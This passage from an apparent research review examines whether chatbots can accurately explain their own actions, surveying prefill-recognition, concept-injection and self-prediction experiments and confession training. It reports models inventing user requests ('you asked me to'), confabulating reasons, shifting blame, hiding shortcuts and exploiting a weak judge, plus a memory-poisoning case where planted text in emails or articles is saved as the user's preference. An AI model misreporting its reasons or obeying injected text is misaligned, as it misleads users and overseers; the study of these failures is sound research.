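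Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual preference without recognising the prefill, or recognised it and went along with it anyway:

| Where the text was inserted | Recognised it but followed it | Did not recognise it but returned to its usual preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| An earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

Further tests suggested that recognition depended mainly on whether the text's style matched the model's own, while whether the model returned to its usual preference depended on which option the text favoured. A model's behaviour can therefore show that it has corrected for an inserted answer even when it claims the answer as its own.

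In longer and more realistic records, the models relied on other clues. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a coding session as their own if it had succeeded. Users are more likely to ask about work that went wrong, which these models were less likely to claim. In some of the tests, the software had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason for its judgement, and its answers changed substantially when the researchers removed them.

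Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of prefilled transcripts in which the assistant had behaved badly. It may have detected that it hadn't written them, or it may tend to disown bad behaviour even when it did write the transcript. Wang and colleagues couldn't easily tell which, because they had no comparable transcripts of misconduct that the model had written itself.

Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything in the coding sessions, including most of its own successful work. Yet it had the best overall score in a separate test, in which researchers replaced some of the assistant's replies in ordinary conversations. Its score of 0.80 means it would rate a randomly chosen replacement as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original about 80% of the time. Both results can hold because a model can tell two sources apart and still be strongly biased toward one answer, as in the word-pair experiments.

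A habit of disowning its own text could help explain why Claude told Dwyer "that was your message!" But the researchers' question suggested that someone might have inserted text, and Dwyer's did not. When the researchers just asked models to continue an altered conversation, the models almost never mentioned the alteration, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

### Does a chatbot keep anything besides its text?

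These experiments mostly show models judging text by its content and appearance, which an outsider with the same transcript could also do. Whether a model has any other evidence depends on what remains of the computation that produced its answer.

A common argument is that the software sends the model only text, so if nobody wrote down the reason for an answer, the model's explanation can match that reason only by coincidence.

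The reply is that this describes what the software sends, but not what the model computes from it. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When it later processes a token at position t, it compares that token with the keys of earlier tokens and takes a weighted sum of their values:

information read at position t = Σ a(t, s) · v(s), summed over all positions s up to t

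Here v(s) is the value computed at position s, and a(t, s) is its weight. The values depend on the model's internal processing at position s, so they can include information that never appeared in the text, such as which other words the model was close to writing.

This works even if the provider has deleted the stored values. In the usual design, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so adding a question at the end doesn't change the values before it. If the same model processes the same text again, it computes the same values, apart from tiny numerical differences. But if the harness has removed the chain of thought that led to an answer, the model recomputes the answer's values without whatever that reasoning contributed.

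*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) credits a writer known as Janus with informing its work on how information flows through a model. Information can move forward through the text and up through the layers in any order, so there are C(m + n, n) routes between two points that are m positions and n layers apart. There are three routes across two positions and one layer, and vastly more across realistic distances. The design therefore doesn't rule out access to past internal states, but the number of routes doesn't show that a model uses any of them when asked to explain itself.

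### Planting a word in a model's earlier activity

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models use this information by changing Claude's internal activity without changing the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* counts a report as introspection only if it is accurate, depends on the internal state it describes, and could not be inferred from what the model has already written. The model must also register the state as its own, rather than just being pushed towards saying a particular word. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments give only indirect evidence for this last condition.

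The method is to record the model's activations for a concept, such as bread, and subtract its average activations for other words:

v(bread) = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words

The researcher then adds this difference, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the model's activations as it reads unrelated text. In one experiment, Lindsey told the models that a researcher might plant a "thought" this way and asked whether they noticed one. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without a planted concept, neither claimed to notice one.

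Another experiment bears more directly on why a model gave an answer. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and prefilled the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey had planted the concept of bread while Claude was processing the sentence, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word.

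The controls make this result fairly convincing. Planting a different concept tested whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Planting the matching concept only after the prefilled word didn't make Claude accept the word. Lindsey also checked that Claude could still copy the original sentence, in case the planted concept had overwritten what it read. The visible text was the same whether Claude accepted or disowned the word, so its judgment must have depended partly on its earlier internal activity.

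When Claude accepted the planted word, it invented an explanation for why the word had come to mind. In one published example it was confident in the explanation, and in another it seemed to find the explanation bizarre and backed away from it. Claude didn't mention the real cause, which was Lindsey's intervention. So a model can use its earlier activity to judge whether it meant an answer and still make up the reason for that answer.

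*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a similar effect in Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers asked the model to answer a question and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. They used pairs of prompts, one that specified the topic and one that left it open. When they prefilled an answer to the open prompt with text on a particular topic, Llama correctly reported a prefill. It stopped reporting one when they replaced the stored keys and values for the user's words with those from the specific prompt. Mismatched stored values could also make it report a prefill that had never happened.

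The researchers interpret the stored values as the model's intention. However, if they replaced everything stored for the user's message, the later computation in effect received a different question. Llama's judgement might then have depended on whether the answer fitted that question, rather than on any plan it had made. Lindsey's planted word is harder to explain this way, because Claude could still reproduce the original sentence.

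### What happened when others repeated the experiments

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested the argument about stored values more directly. They planted a concept in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, and stopped planting it before asking the model about it. The text was fixed in advance, so only the stored values could reveal the concept.

When the researchers asked Qwen a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% with a planted concept and 0.2% without one. When they added a summary of Lindsey's results and a document explaining how a model could read its earlier states, the probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. Information about the planted concept was therefore available, but whether Qwen reported it depended heavily on the prompt.

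The same document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B, cutting its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. Qwen did best, at 84%, when the researchers asked vaguely whether any concept seemed salient and gave it meaningless filler text. A user can't know which wording will get the most accurate answer from a particular model.

Inside Qwen, the signal for "yes" was strong in the later layers but weakened sharply in the last two or three. Training may have taught models to deny such abilities. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that removing internal directions linked to refusal from Gemma3-27B raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

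Detecting a planted concept is easier than identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's first experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Averaged over planting strengths, Qwen detected a planted concept in at most 53.9% of trials at any layer and named the right one in at most 13.9%. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% for detection and 12.9% for correct naming.

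"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, accounting for 74.8% of Qwen's and 21.3% of Llama's. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whereas partial recognition of the planted concept should have produced guesses related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened and then fill in what it was, and they compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain themselves. A chatbot could similarly be correct in registering its own edit as odd, but give a stock reason for it.

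Even the detection is disputed, because planting a concept may just make a model more likely to answer "yes". In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that this explained all the apparent detections in Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. They still found partial introspection on tasks that a model could not solve by answering "yes" more often. *Introspection or entropy?* is more sceptical, and argues that current open models' reports do not meet the condition of coming from inside the model, and that the models do not register the reported states as their own, which is the other condition.

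Lederman and Mahowald found a milder version of the problem. At one of the better settings, Qwen with a planted concept said it felt that it had hands 29% of the time and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3% of the time. Both rates were lower than its rate of reporting a planted thought, so a tendency to say yes didn't explain the whole effect. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to report a planted thought in another model as in itself.

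Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report a further objection, which Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel raised in 2026. Models that detect planted concepts can't reliably distinguish a change to their internal activity from a matching change to their input, so they may be detecting only that something is unusual, wherever it came from. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues don't know whether Qwen could make the distinction. They claim only that it can report an intervention, not that it monitors its own thinking.

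Together, these results refute the claim that a model can draw only on its text. They are much weaker evidence that it can explain an ordinary decision. A planted concept is a single, artificially strong signal, and the models still often missed or misnamed it. A decision to cut a paragraph may result from many weak influences, and none of these experiments tested whether a model can report a combination like that.

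### A choice that did not exist until the model stated it

Sometimes a model has no earlier choice to report. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, September 2026) describes a guessing game with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Shkolnikov gave each model a list of ten options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Later, he asked which option it had chosen.

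Every run had identical text up to that question, including the word "DONE", which Shkolnikov's software supplied. The same model with the same text has the same internal state, so the secret number couldn't be 3 in one run and 7 in another. The models' answers were spread across the ten options, and could change if the question came at a different point in the game. A user who asked only once would get one definite answer that sounded like a memory.

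The models' answers were consistent with a secret choice when it appeared in the prompt or conversation. If the prompt specified option 8 as the secret choice, they assigned it about 99.9% probability when asked. When Shkolnikov let a model pick an option at random and added its pick to the conversation, its later answers matched that pick in about 99% of cases.

The models likewise gave reasons for whichever option was in the conversation. In a control, the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason for it, such as the option being an even number, and the models repeated that reason. They could therefore report a reason stated in the prompt, but they also gave reasons when the prompt contained none.

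This is consistent with Lindsey's result. A model's earlier activity can make some answers more likely than others, and Claude seems to have used that information when it judged whether it had meant to say "bread". But chatbots usually pick each word partly at random from the likely ones, and the earlier activity can't contain the result of a random choice that hasn't happened yet.

Suppose that in 30 runs with the same text and settings, the applicant's assistant would cut the paragraph about the career break 22 times and keep it eight times. The assistant could faithfully explain what made the cut likely, but not why this run cut the paragraph when another kept it, because that difference began with a random draw. If the assistant had first planned the cut in its chain of thought, the draw would have come earlier, and the plan would be a real commitment that the assistant could report later,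 provided the harness had kept it.

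## Why would the invented reason point to the user or the prompt?

No experiment so far reproduces the applicant's case. The closest gave models a false record of the user's request. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) asked six open-weight reasoning models to write a haiku about a topic such as a cellphone. As each model processed the prompt, Ou left the text unchanged but altered the model's internal activity so that it treated another topic, such as a quark, as the one requested.

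The models almost always adopted the false topic. When Ou told them to repeat the request word for word, they gave the false topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. Ou could score the finished poems of four models, and 95 of 96 were about the false topic.

Ou then added warnings to the prompt. These included a note saying only that something was off, an instruction to re-read the request and check its subject, and, most plainly, the name of the true topic. With any of these warnings, the models wrote about the true topic alone in at most 4% of cases. But the warnings did affect their reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 began to invent things the user had done. When the request was for a haiku about a quark and the false topic was antibiotics, it reasoned that the user had asked about a quark "but then corrected themselves and said antibiotics". In another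 run, it reasoned that the user "probably wanted blockchain but wrote mitochondria by mistake", though the user had written blockchain.

Such stories appeared in 8% of this model's reasoning traces after the vague warning, 33% after the instruction to re-read and 46% after the warning that named the true topic. The other traces, 71% overall, just asserted the false topic. Ou takes the rise as a mark of confabulation: the model invents more as the contradiction becomes plainer. But the wording of the warnings may explain some of the rise, because they were part of the user's message and the plainest one reads like a correction: "Wait, something is off: the user asked for a haiku about a cellphone." A model that has registered "quark" and then reads this could reasonably infer that the user had changed their mind. The model's choice of topic is harder to defend, because it nearly always wrote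 about the false topic, although its story sometimes made the true topic the correction and sometimes the false one. When the prompt really did ask for the other topic, with no alteration, the same model obeyed the plainest warning in 6 of 8 cases.

In a smaller trial, the model came closer to saying "you asked me to". Ou made it treat a rule about answering haiku requests with sonnets as part of the user's request. When asked for a haiku, the model wrote a sonnet, and when the user questioned whether that was really the request, it insisted that it was. It wrote a haiku only after the user spelled out the true request, and its reasoning then described this as a change of mind. Ou gives one example of this exchange and doesn't report how often it happened.

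The study has one author, and its models have 7 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The rates for invented stories come from 72 traces from one of the smallest models. An AI judge sorted the traces and agreed with Ou on 21 of the 24 that Ou also sorted by hand. The experiment also altered the model's activity in a way that nothing in an ordinary chat does. It shows that a false record of the request can lead a model to cite things the user never said, but it doesn't explain how such a record would arise in normal use.

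The applicant could check whether the assistant has the request wrong by asking it to quote the message that asked for the career break to be removed. If it quotes a sentence the applicant never wrote, its record of the request may be wrong, as in Ou's experiment. If it correctly quotes "Please cut this to one page", the record is intact, and the false request probably arose while the assistant was composing its explanation. The check is imperfect because asking for a quotation may itself prompt the assistant to invent one.

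### Most edits in a chat do follow a request

An assistant usually makes the edits its user asked for. Suppose users had requested 95 of every 100 cuts like the one in the cover letter. A model that always answered "you asked me to" without checking the conversation would be right 95% of the time, and training on such conversations could teach it to answer that way. This would also explain why the invented reason points to the user. Most chats have only two parties, so the user is the obvious candidate for any cause outside the assistant.

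Nobody seems to have tested this idea on self-explanations. The nearest evidence is from *MIRAGE*, in which models answered questions about images that the researchers had not supplied. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions like those often used in benchmark tests, most of them did so 90% to 100% of the time. But when the researchers acknowledged that there was no image and told the model to guess, its answers became less accurate, which suggests that it had not been knowingly guessing before. An assistant explaining an edit might similarly assume that the user asked for it, since edits usually follow a request.

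The weakness of this account is that the assistant could see from the conversation that there was no such request. The account also needs to specify in advance which actions users commonly ask for. In the Einstein experiment, models mostly gave their own reasons for leaving him out, such as wanting a diversity of fields. That fits the account, because few users ask for a list of great scientists without Einstein, but almost any result would fit if researchers could decide afterwards which requests count as common.

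### A "why" question asks for a reason

The question "Why did you remove the paragraph about my career break?" assumes that the assistant knows why. To answer "I don't know", the assistant has to reject that assumption, which models often fail to do. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into questions that assumed, with varying force, that the claim was true. Even with reasoning switched on, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. When the user demanded an article with evidence for the claim, the figure was 37% to 70%.

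The researchers also read 240 answers in which two open models had supported false claims. The models had fabricated evidence in about 12% of them, nearly always because the user had asked for a piece of writing that backed the claim. A request for support can therefore lead a model to invent evidence, and a request for a reason might similarly lead it to invent a reason.

But these were claims about the world, and a model may accept a false claim because it lacks the correct information. The applicant's question isn't false in the same way, since something did cause the cut. This account also explains only why the assistant gives a reason, not why the reason involves the user, unless the question itself suggests that someone asked for the cut, as in "Who told you to take that out?"

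### The real reason is no longer in the context

If the harness has removed the assistant's earlier reasoning, the assistant has little to work from besides the applicant's request and the finished letter. Only the request looks like a reason, so the assistant may treat "one page" as if it meant "leave out the career break". This would explain both why the stated reason is false and why it points to the applicant.

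Some evidence suggests that a written record of its reasons helps a model avoid false explanations. In Wu's experiment with swapped choices, DeepSeek-R1 was much more likely to defend a choice it hadn't made if its first answer had contained no reasons. But models also give false explanations when their reasoning is kept. Hao and colleagues quote one answer in which a model reported that its private reasoning had included an "emotionally charged instruction" to avoid Einstein. The planted reason was evidently still available in that run, yet in most runs the models gave a different one.

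### The assistant mistakes who wrote something

An assistant may find a real approval in its context but credit it to the wrong person, which is the best-documented cause of false claims about users. In the word-pair experiment, models attributed most of their own words to the user when the question came after a delay. In Dwyer's session, the log contains the line that Claude misattributed.

Mistaking who said something can affect what a model does as well as what it says. Besides repeating a model's mistake in a user message, Chen and colleagues presented it as a tool result or an entry in the system's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels made the model significantly more likely to reject the mistake openly. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, never openly rejected wrong calculations that appeared only in its own reasoning, but it rejected 60% of them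 when they also appeared in a user message and 87% when they appeared in memory.

Models that confuse who said what don't always attribute the words to the user. *XYEval* (2026) gave coding agents misleading advice from a user and found that the agents often presented it as their own idea, with phrases such as "I think" more than doubling. Confusion alone therefore doesn't explain why a chatbot would say "you asked me to". The model must also be biased towards attributing things to the user, and the word-pair experiment found such a bias in some models but not in all conditions. This account also can't explain the applicant's case as described, because the context contains no request to remove the career break that the assistant could misattribute.

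### Inserted text that looks like the user's

Sometimes the assistant reads the role tags correctly, but the tags are misleading. According to Claude Platform Docs' *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, Claude treats a user message as coming from the end user and a system message as coming from the application's developer. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic tells developers to put reminders from the harness in a separate system message, never in the same block as the user's words.

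Conversely, on most other current models, a harness can use a system message to pass on something the user typed while Claude was working. If Claude later said "you asked me to", it would be right, even though the request was labelled "system". Someone who searched only the messages labelled "user" would wrongly conclude that Claude had made up the request.

Hao and colleagues ran a small test of where an instruction is placed. When it was in the user's message, the model attributed the omission to the user. With the instruction in the system prompt, the model no longer did this, but it wrongly described the instruction as part of "the assistant's think section". This was a case study, and it doesn't report how often models respond in these ways.

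An assistant with memory can save a stranger's text as the user's preference. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) describes an experiment that planted a line in an article, an email, a search result or a shared document, then checked whether assistants saved it as a preference for short answers or answers without warnings. On the stricter count, Gemini saved it in 94% to 97% of episodes and DeepSeek in all of them. GLM saved it in 3% of episodes with emails and 56% with articles, and Claude Haiku rarely saved it. If the user later asked why an answer had no warnings, an assistant with such a note could reply "you prefer it that way" and accurately report its notes, even though the user had never said so.

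As a defence, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that harness designers mark outside text as data and never count it as the user's consent. In a test with a scripted model, the software's permission checker followed this rule. It is still unclear whether the markings change how a real model behaves. The study also describes a problem in which a harness rule gives authority to any text inside reminder tags, and recalled memories appear inside the same tags.

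Hidden insertions could explain many reasons that look invented to the user, but nobody outside the companies can measure how many.

### Training to avoid blame or to please

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. If raters prefer an assistant that seems blameless, or one that gives them credit, training could favour reasons like "you asked me to". These two explanations lead to different predictions, and the evidence against the first is stronger.

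In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each one to an author aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and most of the models usually attributed it to one of the adults. After each of 603 sessions, Lee revealed the correct ages and asked the model why it had chosen as it did. The models blamed something external in only four of their explanations, three of which came from DeepSeek V4.

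A strong habit of avoiding blame should have produced more than four explanations that blamed something external. That figure is less conclusive than it looks, because some of the 603 sessions had no mistakes to excuse, especially those with Claude Fable 5, which matched 94% of the answers correctly in the basic version of the task. But DeepSeek V4 made at least one mistake in 39 of 42 sessions of that version, and still blamed something external in only 3 of its 114 explanations overall. Lee searched for set word patterns, which may miss subtler excuses. "External" also included the texts and the set-up, so the study didn't measure how often models blamed the user or invented a request. The models had also just seen the right answers, which made it harder to defend their mistakes.

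DeepSeek V4's explanations were often apologetic. It thanked the user at the start of 108 of them and used a word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping" in 68, often about its own reasoning. Yet it was the least accurate and most confident of the six models in the basic version. Its self-criticism may have been a style that people like to read, and it was not a sign of better judgement.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, tested blame more directly. They wrote 100 accounts of failures in which either the AI agent or the human's instructions could have been at fault. Six models each judged every case twice, once in the role of the agent and once as an outside reviewer. Depending on the model, in 5% to 29% of cases it blamed something outside the agent when playing the agent, but blamed the agent when reviewing. The opposite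 shift was much rarer, so the models had some tendency to excuse themselves. Even in the agent's role, they blamed the agent in 55% to 95% of cases. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent from both viewpoints in 94% of cases. That figure fell to 42% when the other party was another AI agent instead of a human, which suggests that GPT-5.1 tends to avoid blaming people in particular.

Models can also judge their own actions leniently without blaming anyone. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that ten frontier models often rated an action more favourably when it appeared to be theirs, especially if they had just produced it. An assistant that nobody has corrected yet may therefore be more defensive than the models in Lee's study. But rating its own edit favourably is very different from claiming that the user requested it.

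The idea that chatbots cite users to please them has less evidence for or against it. *Dead Cognitions* (2026) argues that training models for approval leads them to credit users with ideas the models supplied, for example by telling someone with a muddled question what they were "getting at". The paper argues from incentives and doesn't measure how often this happens. Ou guesses, without testing it, that training to be helpful similarly shapes the invented story, so that a model explains a contradiction by politely supposing that the user corrected themselves.

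In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models credit users when the user had at least said something. They asked factual questions, added a hesitant suggestion from the user, and told each model to end its answer by naming any supplied information it had relied on. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was included, but in at most one of four runs when it wasn't.

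| Model | Credited a suggestion that changed the answer | Credited a suggestion that made no difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% |

Nine of the eleven frontier models credited influential suggestions in at most 31% of cases. If training had taught models to credit users whenever possible, these figures should be much higher. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 did so more often, but suggestions changed their answers in fewer than 300 of about 3,400 trials, so most of the credit they gave was probably false. These suggestions were real, so the models named the wrong cause rather than inventing a request. Still, the results show that a model can routinely cite the user largely regardless of whether the user influenced its answer, and that models from the same company differ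 greatly in how often they do this.

### Telling the causes apart

A researcher could separate these causes by taking a log that ends with an unrequested edit, changing one thing at a time, and asking the assistant about the edit many times in each version. Testing the two causes that require text in the context would also require the log to include an approval the assistant wrote or a line the harness inserted.

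| Possible cause | What to change | Expected result if the cause matters | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edits usually follow requests | Swap the edit for one that users seldom ask for | Fewer invented requests | Conjecture, with an analogy from missing images |
| "Why" presupposes a reason | Ask whether the assistant knows the reason before asking for it | More answers of "I don't know" | Tested on factual claims only |
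| Lost reasoning | Keep the original reasoning in the context | More answers that match that reasoning | Partly tested, but not for invented requests |
| Mistaken speaker | State plainly who wrote the approval, without moving it | Fewer claims that the user wrote it | Confusion tested in open models and seen in Claude's logs |
| Hidden insertion | Move the inserted line from a user message to a system message | "You asked me to" becomes "my instructions say" | A small case study, and no rate for real chats |
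| Avoiding blame | Tell the assistant that the edit was a mistake, or that it was a success | More invented requests after criticism | Tested indirectly, mostly with results against it |
| Pleasing the user | The same change | More invented requests after praise | Conjecture, with mixed evidence on giving credit |

A single answer may have more than one cause. An assistant that is asked "why" when it no longer has its original reasoning must find a reason elsewhere, and it could then fall back on a habit of citing requests. To detect such combinations, a researcher would have to vary the suspected causes together as well as separately.

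The experiments would also need many runs if invented requests are rare. A researcher would need about 2,300 runs of each version to reliably detect a fall from 2% to 1% of answers. Starting from logs in which an assistant has already cited an invented request would require fewer runs, since the same context is more likely to produce one again.

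## Can models be trained to give truer accounts of themselves?

Ordinary training rewards a single answer for many things at once, such as being correct, helpful and safe. A model can therefore learn to hide a shortcut that would cost it reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that asks for a second output and rewards it only for honesty. OpenAI tried this on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, in four steps:

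1. The model answers the user, and the training process rewards the answer in the usual way.
2. A system message asks for a confession, a report on the answer the model has just given.
3. The model lists every explicit and implicit instruction that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession alone. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses nothing by admitting a fault.

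In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its chain of thought that its counts might not be exact, but it still put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if it had counted. In its confession, it checked the counts and reported that it had not met the requirement.

The reward model scores how complete and well supported the confession is, without needing to be told in advance whether the answer broke a rule. This assumes that a true account is easier to support than an invented one. To test this, OpenAI trained a model with a weak judge whose scoring it could exploit. The model learned to do so with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until they admitted nearly all its failures.

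### What a confession or a denial is worth

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess in 4.4% of cases on average. It hid a larger share of its failures than that, because the 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those with nothing to confess. A summary on DeepLearning.AI's website, *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, breaks down the results of five tests for hallucination, which here means stating something false as fact:

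| | Confessed | Did not confess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The four figures add up to only 95.3%, and the summary doesn't account for the rest. Leaving out the missing cases gives:

P(error | confession) = 39.2 ÷ (39.2 + 11.0) ≈ 0.78

P(no error | no confession) = 42.2 ÷ (42.2 + 2.9) ≈ 0.94

Before knowing whether the model confessed or denied an error, a reader would put the chance of one at about 44%. A confession raises it to 78%, and a denial lowers it to 6%. If all the missing cases were unconfessed errors, the chance after a denial would be about 15%.

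These figures depend on how often the model makes mistakes, and the tests provoked many. The model confessed to 93% of its errors, but it also confessed to errors in 21% of its correct answers. If it behaved the same way when only 50 of every 1,000 answers contained an error, it would confess to about 47 real errors and 196 that it hadn't made, so only 19% of its confessions would be true. Its denials would be right more than 99% of the time, but a reader would learn little from them because 95% of the answers were correct to begin with.

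### Errors the model does not recognise

OpenAI found that nearly all the missing confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Rewarding honesty can't fix this. If a model has learned the wrong date for a battle, it will probably use the same date when it checks its answer, and can then honestly report that the answer is correct. Checking again helps mainly with faults that the model already suspected or can find from the text, such as a wrong word count.

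Models may miss some errors because of where the errors appear. Chen and colleagues tested whether models reject a mistake more readily under a different role tag, and also varied the label around the mistake. An open model explicitly rejected about 17% of the mistakes that appeared only in its own reasoning. The rate rose to 30% when the mistakes were repeated in a system message under a nonsense label, and to 70% when the label was "memory". A confession might therefore catch more errors if the harness presented the answer as someone else's work, but Chen and colleagues did not test confessions.

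The method can also miss invented requests. If the assistant believed that the applicant had asked it to remove the career break, it could list this among its instructions and report that it had complied. The reward model scores the list for completeness, and adding an invented instruction doesn't make the list incomplete. The confession also covers only whether the answer followed the instructions, not what caused the assistant to write it. A related experiment shows the difference. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) trained a model to admit simple factual errors, which also made it much more willing to disclose secret instructions. But the model reported those instructions whether or not it had carried them out.

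### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour. They asked each model to predict one property of the answer it would give to a prompt, such as its second letter or whether it was an even number. They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its real behaviour and didn't let it reason in writing before predicting. On types of prompt that weren't in the training, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

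An outsider might have learned as much from the same examples, so Binder and colleagues also trained a second model on the same facts about the first:

self-advantage = first model's accuracy about itself − second model's accuracy about the first

If both rely only on the examples, neither should have a consistent advantage. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) later used the same comparison for questions about causes.

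| Study | What the models predicted | First model about itself | Second model about the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binder and colleagues | Properties of Llama 70B's answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Binder and colleagues | Properties of GPT-4o's answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether Llama 70B would give way to a user's challenge | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |
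| Li and colleagues | How removing a hint would affect Qwen3-8B's answer | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Li and colleagues | How altering Qwen3-8B's internal activity would affect its output | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) |

The first two rows are good evidence that the models used something beyond the training examples. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at about 35%. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, with no new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

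Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out what it would answer, then uses that answer to report the requested property. This would explain why it failed to predict properties of long answers, such as the sentiment of a film review it would write. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that a model simulating itself has information an outsider lacks, but argue that it could do this without representing its own internal states. Simulating an answer also doesn't show why the model would give it.

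The third row is the closest to a question about the user's influence. The model had to predict whether it would change its answer if a user asked, "Are you sure?" After training, it did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the outside model did at least as well.

### Training models to report what influenced them

Li and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions. They trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether Qwen's answer would change if the hint were removed, and to what. The copy scored 83.4% on new questions, compared with 8.9% for untrained Qwen, which seldom predicted any change. The copy may have succeeded by working out how Qwen would answer the question without the hint, which would be harder for a different model.

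The advantage may depend on similarity between models rather than on self-knowledge. In another task, Li and colleagues gave models patterns from inside Llama-3.1-8B and trained them to describe what each pattern represented. The older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 out of 100, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B itself (76.2), while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a similar finding from a study of judgements about language, in which similarity between models largely explained their apparent advantage in reporting on themselves. Such training can be useful even when models have no advantage in explaining themselves. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in their experiment, but the gains from training carried over to prompts from a new source.

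Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report how much each consideration had counted in a decision. They trained GPT-4o on the choices of 100 imaginary buyers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each buyer scored an option by adding up five features, such as ceiling height, multiplied by random weights:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

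The training examples showed the choices but not the weights behind them. When GPT-4o was asked for the weights, the ones it reported correlated at 0.54 with the ones it was using, where 1 is a perfect match. After further training on correct reports for half of the buyers, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74. Without any of this training, GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.10, so common sense could not explain the result.

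The extra training also helped with new characters, for whom GPT-4o had to rely on its own assumptions about what they would want. The correlation for these characters rose from 0.46 to 0.71. This result is more useful because nobody had planted those weights, but they are also easier to guess from common sense. Without a second model for comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain came from knowledge that only GPT-4o had. Plunkett and colleagues didn't test whether the model was introspecting, and they note that learning the choices might also have taught it to describe them.

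### Describing a habit learned in training

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of a Llama model, each to have a known habit, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained an adapter, a small addition to a model's weights, that makes each copy describe its habit. The adapter also drew at least one correct description from 50 of 56 models with unfamiliar habits, even though these models had been trained not to reveal them. A very small adapter did fairly well, which suggests that the information was already in the models. But the adapter also made models report habits they didn't have, and Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that it produces introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

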